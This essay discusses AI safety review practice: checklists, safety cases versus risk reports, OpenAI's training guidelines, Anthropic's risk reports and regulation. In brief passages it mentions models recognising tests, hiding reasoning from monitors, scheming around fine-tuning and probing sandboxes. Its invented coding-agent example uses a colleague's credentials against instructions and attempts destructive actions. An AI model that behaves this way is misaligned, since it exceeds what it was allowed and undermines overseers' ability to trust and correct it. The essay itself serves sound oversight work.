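People can also use a checklist every time and still miss what it is meant to catch. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener interviewed airline pilots and watched crews at work for *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), a NASA report. They found pilots answering from memory, running several items together and losing their place after an interruption. Pilots who had seen a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights could look at it in the wrong position and still see it as correctly set.

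In August 1988, the crew of a Delta Air Lines flight at Dallas went through their checklist before take-off. The first officer gave the correct reply for the flaps, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", but investigators concluded that the crew had never extended them. The aircraft crashed just after leaving the runway, killing 14 of the 108 people on board.

Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots reply with the actual setting instead of "set" or "checked". That is good advice, but the Delta crew's reply was specific and still wrong. In a safety review, unlike in a cockpit, reviewers can demand the record along with the reply. Suppose an evaluator has to confirm that staff tested the version they plan to release. An evaluator who has answered yes six times will probably do so again without looking. If the evaluator has to copy one identifier from the test logs and another from the release system,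 a mismatch is hard to miss.

Long checklists encourage people to take shortcuts. When it announced the 2009 surgical results, the Harvard School of Public Health advised that checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real conditions.

### The Nimrod safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older safety-critical industries. Experience in one of those industries shows that a safety case can turn into a long checklist that nobody believes in.

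On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached an air duct that was very hot. BAE Systems, the defence company responsible for the design, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which was a good opportunity to discover this danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined why the danger was missed.

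Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of further work, yet presented the task as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risks.

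The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose a team is preparing to release the seventh version of its coding agent. It copies the document for the sixth version, changes the name and updates the scores. The document lists 50 hazards. For 20 of them, including the possibility that a contractor gives the agent live credentials, the entry is "further testing recommended". The team writes in the summary that it has "identified and assessed" 50 hazards, which is true in a sense. The senior reviewer, who has used the sixth version for months without trouble, reads the summary and signs. The team has completed every section of the document without anyone considering whether the seventh version is safe.

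Barrett and colleagues cite experts who fear that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" unless outsiders examine them thoroughly. They also describe an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved thought the review succeeded partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. QinetiQ was also an outsider, so independence helps only if the reviewer examines the safety case thoroughly.

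### A checklist of doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety argument. Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of about 20 questions to help developers find defeaters in the argument that a model can't do much to help with cyberattacks. The questions cover faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the argument and the judges' biases.

One item is to check whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. The example given is "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, which may have a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims supporting it. Suppose a company claims that its model gives attackers no significant uplift, and counts a 20% saving of time as significant. The supporting test shows only that attackers with the model broke into no more systems than attackers without it. If they broke into the same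 systems in half the time, the main claim is false even though the test result is accurate.

Another item covers circular tests, which depend on the conclusion they are supposed to support. For instance, evaluators who assume that a model can't sustain a long attack may give it only ten minutes per task. The model then fails every task that needs an hour, and the evaluators cite those failures as proof of their assumption.

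For the item on confirmation bias, the team checks whether it has looked for evidence against its own claim. In the example, evaluators notice that their test task is particularly difficult and replace it with an easier one. This makes their argument stronger, because failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one.

Other items are too vague to catch any problems. One is "Have you acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable?", and anyone can answer yes to that immediately. The item on risks that come easily to mind has a better example, in which the team has to name at least one kind of attack that nobody is discussing in the literature.

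Barrett and colleagues expect the checklist to work in combination with other ways of finding doubts. The team that writes the safety case would use it in regular sessions, along with premortems and automated searches. Staff from other teams would then look for more doubts, followed by outside reviewers, and the team would revise the argument after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this process to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased, but in opposite directions.

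### Which doubts to investigate first

A search like this can produce more doubts than a team has time to resolve. Barrett and colleagues had their panel of language models assess eight doubts about the cyber argument, and the panel estimated that seven were more likely than not to be justified. For example, it gave a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their choice of tasks under pressure. The exception, at 19%, was the doubt that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning. The researchers expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts, so the order of that work matters.

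They would start with any doubt about the logic of the argument, because there is no point in refining the evidence for a step that doesn't follow. Next come doubts that would force the team to restructure the argument or redesign the system, since such changes can make earlier work useless. The team ranks the remaining doubts with a formula:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

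Probability is the estimated chance that the doubt is justified. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team showed the doubt to be unfounded. Effort is the team's rating, up to 1, of the work required. The team sets the weights for these three factors beforehand, so a small team might give effort more weight.

The worked example uses equal weights and compares two doubts about whether the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within a week. One is that monitoring may not detect the attack quickly enough, and the other is that the developer may not follow its emergency procedure.

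| | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring may be too slow | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| The company may not follow its procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore investigate the monitoring first. But impact hardly affects either score, because it is so much smaller than probability. Suppose two doubts each need an effort of 0.5. A trivial one has a probability of 0.8 and an impact of 0.01, while a serious one has a probability of 0.2 and an impact of 0.5. The formula gives the trivial doubt 1.62 and the serious doubt 1.40. If it multiplied probability by impact instead of adding them, and still divided by effort, the serious doubt would score 0.2 and the trivial one 0.016. Barrett and colleagues recognise the imbalance and advise teams to test how much the weights change the order, but multiplying seems simpler.

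Dividing by effort moves the hardest doubts to the bottom of the list, where a team will not have reached them by launch day. It is very hard to investigate whether a model behaves the same way in real use as in tests, so that doubt could end up there every time. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues follow, even if the team runs out of time, the main claim counts as unsupported until the team has refuted each doubt, changed the system or argument to deal with it, or explicitly accepted the remaining risk.

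### OpenAI's guidelines as a checklist

OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training, published on 28 September 2026, fall under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release. OpenAI presents them as early guidance for safety cases, but many of the points would also work as checklist items.

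Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This rule is meant to keep training from teaching the model to hide its thoughts from monitors. A checklist is well suited to enforcing it, because an engineer in a hurry could easily include the reasoning in what the grader sees and think it harmless.

Other points need more specific wording before a reviewer can check them. The left column below summarises guidelines that The Indian Express reports, and the right column suggests what a reviewer could ask to see.

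| OpenAI's guideline | What a reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Clean the training data with AI agents and manual review | The number of examples that people read, and the share they removed |
| Track whether models recognise tests, and set blocking thresholds | The threshold and the latest measurement |
| Have snapshots from training attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch | The snapshots used, the date, and a list of services they have not yet attacked |
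| Keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter | The name of anyone who could override the protection |
| Alert someone on call and pause the affected run automatically | The time from alarm to pause in the last drill |

Several of these points address what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. A list based on an incident works well against a repeat of it but less well against a failure nobody has seen, so OpenAI asks for feedback and expects the guidelines to change.

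By November, OpenAI had adopted a rule to train frontier models with no live internet access. This rule is easier to check than most of the September points. OpenAI's teams also have their strongest models continually try to escape. The company's 30-minute limit for dismissing a security alert, which Help Net Security described in August, is another good template for a checklist item because it includes a number and a procedure for when nobody can meet it.

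### A checklist for a release review

The list below covers the errors that reviewers are most likely to make in a release review. For each item, reviewers must supply a document, a number or a name rather than a tick.

| | What staff must enter | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The identifier of the tested snapshot, from the test logs, and of the snapshot for release, from the release system | Testing one version and releasing another |
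| 2 | The dated document that sets out the claim, the results that would refute it and the default, with the name of the person outside the team who approved it | Moving the threshold after seeing the results |
| 3 | The number of test runs, including discarded and repeated ones, the number of failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Claiming that failures are rarer than the test can show |
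| 4 | The share of models with planted flaws that passed the same tests, and the share of sound models that failed | Taking a pass as strong evidence when a flawed model would also pass |
| 5 | The failure rate with and without signs that the task is a test | Mistaking good behaviour in tests for good behaviour at work |
| 6 | The name of each grader, human or AI, the number of planted failures it caught, and the name of the person who read a random sample of passes | Missing failures, or checking only the unwelcome results |
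| 7 | The log of anomalies since the last review, with the number of normal runs | Getting used to warning signs |
| 8 | Each judge's probability, as written before any discussion | Following a senior colleague, or losing a minority's concern in a summary |
| 9 | The weakest step in the argument and the judges' confidence in it | Being more confident in the whole argument than in one of its necessary steps |
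| 10 | Every doubt still open, with the name of the person who accepts the risk | Presenting unfinished work as complete, as in the Nimrod safety case |
| 11 | The best objection to release, the name of the person who raised it, and the written answer | Hearing only the case for release |
| 12 | The number and kind of incidents that would make the company withdraw the model, and the name of the person on call who can do it | Having no plan for being wrong |

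Item 3 shows why the wording matters. Suppose the coding agent completes 31,400 tasks with one destructive action. If the item were "Staff ran at least 30,000 tasks", the team could truthfully tick it. When staff have to enter the upper bound, they find it is about 1 in 6,600, which is too high to support the claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

Staff should pause to fill in this checklist at several points in the work, as surgeons do with theirs. They need to complete item 2 before testing starts, because it is worthless afterwards. They can fill in items 3 to 9 before the judges meet to discuss a verdict, and the rest before anyone approves the release. The person who ran the tests should read out the entries, because that person is the most likely to know which numbers are unreliable and may otherwise be too junior to interrupt.

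The company also has to decide what a missing entry means, or staff will write "not measured" as automatically as they would tick a box. Few developers could give a good figure for item 4 today. A fair rule would let the review continue without one, but the judges would then have to give no weight to a pass. For items 1, 2 and 10, a missing entry should stop the release, because staff can always supply it.

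A developer can check whether its reviewers still read the list by occasionally planting an error in it, such as the wrong identifier in item 1, and seeing who notices. The list will also need new items. OpenAI's tests missed several failures of its long-running model that staff later saw in internal use, and a list of known errors would not have covered them either. Each such failure may deserve an item, but the team should merge or drop another to make room, because reviewers will start to skim a list of 40.

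## Writing down the judgement

A completed checklist gives the judges most of the facts they need, but someone still has to write down what they concluded and why, so that colleagues, the board and outside reviewers can check it later. The developer can ask for a safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe, or a risk report, which gathers the evidence for and against that conclusion.

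### Arguing for safety or gathering evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and its arguments must convince readers otherwise. Test results alone are not a safety case, because they don't show why the remaining risk is acceptable.

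Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases mainly because writing out an argument exposes its weak steps. It also helps staff see what to reconsider when evidence fails. For example, if the coding agent's permission checks turn out not to work, staff can look up which conclusions relied on them. One team would write the case and another would review it before the company's leaders made a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

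In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms researchers' judgement, because having to argue that a model is safe leads them to look at everything with that aim in mind. He also expects the company to go ahead even without a good case, and to want the document to make it look as good as possible. For a risk report, researchers would instead collect the strongest evidence for and against risk. This would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and any risks that the evidence is too thin to rule out.

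Greenblatt claims that a risk report avoids making advocacy part of the task, but not that it removes the pressure to play down concerns. Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiments support his claim, since the bias in them seems to have entered while participants read the case materials.

Greenblatt considers the objection that developers should have to prove their models safe, and that risk reports drop this requirement. Evidence of danger will often be scarce, and the company can avoid looking for it. Readers may take "no compelling evidence" of danger as permission to continue, but are more likely to want the company to stop if they learn that it can't show its model is safe.

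He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but expects a demand for safety cases to produce mostly bad ones. He doubts that criticism of a badly argued document would lead to strong action, and thinks employees would be less likely to look for signs of danger. He wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. Developers might even include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

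Greenblatt's answer gives better guidance on writing the document than on making the decision. A company could describe a serious danger accurately in a risk report and release the model anyway. But the developer can set the burden of proof separately, by fixing a default before testing. If the default is to restrict the coding agent whenever the claim remains unproven, staff can present the evidence evenly in the risk report without making release any easier.

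Feakins and colleagues make a different criticism, that the AI researchers who promote safety cases have borrowed the name without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system, and update it until they retire the system. They try to remove each hazard, reduce those they can't remove, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Most proposed safety cases for frontier AI instead begin with a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing wrong with it.

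On this view, Greenblatt's objection applies only to bad safety cases, because people writing a good one collect evidence of risk from the start. Feakins and colleagues add that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", the alternative Haddon-Cave recommended after the Nimrod fire. They are right that a document begun after training can't influence how the company trains the model. But the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience in the method, so following established practice more closely would not guarantee honest work.

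### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report under its rewritten policy in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, requires a report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use, and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

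Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish one. These rules matter because a frontier model can become outdated within weeks. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, the report's coverage date, 15 July, was before the release of Claude Opus 5.

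For each danger, Anthropic has to describe how the harm could happen, what its models can do, how well its protections work and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and report where its protections have differed from its earlier description of them. In February, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from their help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

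In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's explanation that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The choice was cautious, but the rating combines the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate, so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether Anthropic found new signs of danger or came to trust its own argument less. Recording the risk and the confidence separately would have made this clear.

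Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" of an internal model than in earlier risk reports. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what its models could do.

thezvi had been sceptical of risk reports, but the August one changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it could have kept to itself. One of them concerned the filters that stop its models helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026, and that logging was off as well. Anthropic had listed the filters among its protections in the February report, while they were still off for contractors. Whenever a developer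 lists a protection, it should therefore also record where the protection runs and when someone last checked.

thezvi is less impressed by the August report's reasoning. He complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. The section on misalignment is a chain of numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic accepts that many of the later claims would fail if this one were false. The section is in effect a safety argument inside a risk report, and setting it out in steps helped thezvi identify which ones he rejects.

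As with Opus 4.6, colleagues criticise each draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The two executives then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

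Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions prevent outsiders from properly assessing the risk. The trust can request a review at any other time but, as thezvi points out, it did not do so for the August report. The terms of review are better than in METR's pilot. Anthropic has no general veto, and reviewers may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

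### What the record should contain

The August report is 186 pages long, and thezvi found it hard to finish. A developer also needs a record of each judgement, about one page long, with links to the detailed evidence. The record should begin with the exact claim and the wording of any threshold that staff applied. Anthropic updated its policy four times between February and July 2026, and two of those updates changed its definition of the threshold for automating AI research. If staff record only that a model was "below the threshold", a later reader may check it against the wrong definition.

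The evidence against the claim should appear next to the evidence for it, in as much detail. If staff discounted an unwelcome result because they thought a tool was broken, they should include both the result and their explanation, so that a reviewer can check whether the tool was broken.

The record should show how confident each judge was before and after the discussion. Anthropic's "0 of 16" did not show this. Once the outcome is known, the company can compare both estimates with it and learn whether discussion makes its judges more accurate.

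Dissenters should write their own entries, because a summary tends to weaken an objection. "I would not let this agent near my own files" can easily become "some concerns about permissions". Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board and trust, but the policy doesn't guarantee that an individual objection will reach them in its original words. Dissenters should also see the final record before anyone approves it, so they can check that it addresses the objection they made.

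The judges should declare their conflicts of interest on the same page. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who have a family relationship, a romantic relationship or a shared home with anyone there. Its procedure for writing and approving risk reports does not require employees to declare similar ties. Nearly all of them may have the same conflict through their shares, but a reader would still want to know whether any judge had promised the model to a customer.

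Staff also need to list what they didn't test. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests under the first version lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it finished one round of testing three days late. The missing techniques matter far more than the delay, because without them a model could have looked less capable than it was. A list of gaps is most useful if staff explain how each one could change the conclusion.

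Finally, the record should name the person who made the decision. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for the person who accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further. If the record names only a committee, each member can later believe that someone else was responsible for dealing with the doubt that mattered.

### When to reopen the judgement

A safety judgement applies to a particular model in particular conditions, so the record should specify which changes would make the judgement out of date. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in the software and instructions around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once changes exceed either allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

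Results from real use should also be grounds for reopening a judgement. A coding agent exactly at its limit would attempt about five destructive actions in a week of 50,000 tasks. Staff could agree to reopen the judgement if they count 12 or more in a week. An agent at the limit would reach 12 by chance in about one week in 180, whereas one that attempts a destructive action in 1 in 1,000 tasks would average 50 a week and almost certainly reach 12 in its first week. A condition such as "if serious problems emerge" is much weaker, because the people who approved the agent would also decide what counts as serious.

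Staff should reopen the judgement if they discover that something in the record was false, even if no harm has followed. For example, when Anthropic's filters were missing, the absence of known harm was weak reassurance because logging was off, which left the company much less able to find out whether anyone had misused the models.

A judgement also needs an expiry date, because people rarely schedule a review of a decision that seems to be going well, and small changes to a model's tools can add up even when none seems important enough to report.

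### Versions, logs and redactions

When staff correct a record, they should keep the old version and list the changes. Anthropic did this with its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, which it published on 7 April 2026 and corrected three days later. In one correction, it clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who relied on the first version might have trusted the monitoring too much, and can use the list of changes to see what to reconsider.

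The logs behind the record need protection from people and models. One method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate all the later hashes. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside organisation every day, even an administrator who rewrites the whole log can't make it match the hashes held outside.

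Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, or whether anyone left runs out of the log. Staff can look for missing runs by comparing the log with the computing system's count of the jobs it started. Suppose the log contains 3,000 test tasks without a failure, but the system started 3,012. If one of the 12 missing runs was a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 640.

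Companies have good reasons to redact some details from a public record, such as those that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model. Anthropic now discloses every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. It shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Until July, its policy was to share the full text with all regular staff, but it decided some information was too sensitive for such a large group.

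A reader can't judge from the public version whether a redaction hides something important, so someone outside the writing team has to see the original. Anthropic showed METR and its own stress-testing team the text it had redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Greenblatt also wants companies to publish a redaction policy in advance. Reviewers would then check whether the company had followed the policy and whether it had removed key evidence of risk.

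Even a small redaction can hide the main weakness of a record. Readers lose nothing if the coding agent's developer removes its name for an internal tool. But if the developer removes the number of test tasks and publishes only that none failed, readers can't tell that the test was too small.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a record of this kind. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a model report when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and say whether outsiders contributed.

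Companies must update the model report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their justification. For their most capable models, they must normally also update it every six months. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

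California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require an outside audit.

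New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

These rules don't require companies to record each judge's probability estimate or to preserve dissent in the dissenter's own words. A company could comply and still be unable to tell, after an accident, whether anyone on its staff had foreseen the danger.

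### A record for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's evaluators planned to run 10,000 test tasks, but the deadline left time for only 3,000. The agent completed all 3,000 without taking a destructive action. The table shows an honest record of the judgement next to a weak one. Both are invented examples.

| | Honest record | Weak record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On employees' coding tasks over three months, the tested snapshot takes a destructive action outside its authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | The coding agent is safe for internal use |
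| Finding | Not established | Passed |
| Evidence for | No destructive actions in 3,000 tasks, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000; no access to live customer systems | No destructive actions in thousands of tests |
| Evidence against | The agent used a colleague's credentials in 2 tasks, against its instructions, but changed nothing | No significant issues |
| Known gaps | 7,000 planned tasks not run; only 30 tasks involved clearing out old files, so the bound for those is about 1 in 10; no check of whether the agent recognises tests | Testing will continue after launch |
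| Confidence in the claim, before and after discussion | Lead evaluator: 60%, then 50%. Infrastructure engineer: 70%, then 40%. Research manager: 90%, then 80% | The team is highly confident |
| Dissent | Infrastructure engineer: "People will approve deletions without reading them. Block them all until we have run the other tests." | Concerns were discussed and addressed |
| Conflicts of interest | All three judges own company shares; the research manager has promised the agent to two teams by Friday | None listed |
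| Decision | Apply the default: employees may use the agent but must approve every command that deletes or overwrites something. The head of engineering decided this on 9 March and accepts the risk in the dissent because backups can restore files within an hour | Approved by the safety committee |
| Reopen if | Staff count 12 destructive attempts in a week or find one hidden deletion; anyone changes the model, its tools or its permissions; or 9 June arrives | Serious problems emerge |

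The team could defend almost every entry in the weak record. The agent did pass the tests it took, 3,000 tasks can fairly be called "thousands", and the judges did discuss the engineer's concern. But a board member who read the record would not learn that the test was about a tenth of the size needed to support the claim, or that the engineer became much less confident during the discussion.

"Not established" doesn't mean the agent is unsafe. An agent exactly at the limit would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure about 74% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would do so about 55% of the time, so the clean result barely helps to tell them apart. After the discussion, the judges on average think the claim is more likely true than false. They can reasonably think so and still agree that they haven't shown it.

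The default lets the company collect the missing evidence while people use the agent. In two weeks, employees will give it about 100,000 tasks. Staff can record now that they will consider the claim established if the logs show no more than three destructive attempts in that time, including any that employees refuse to approve. Three attempts would give an upper bound of about 1 in 12,900 tasks, low enough to allow for the grader missing a fifth of the attempts. If the logs show four or more, the finding remains "not established" and employees continue to approve each deletion.
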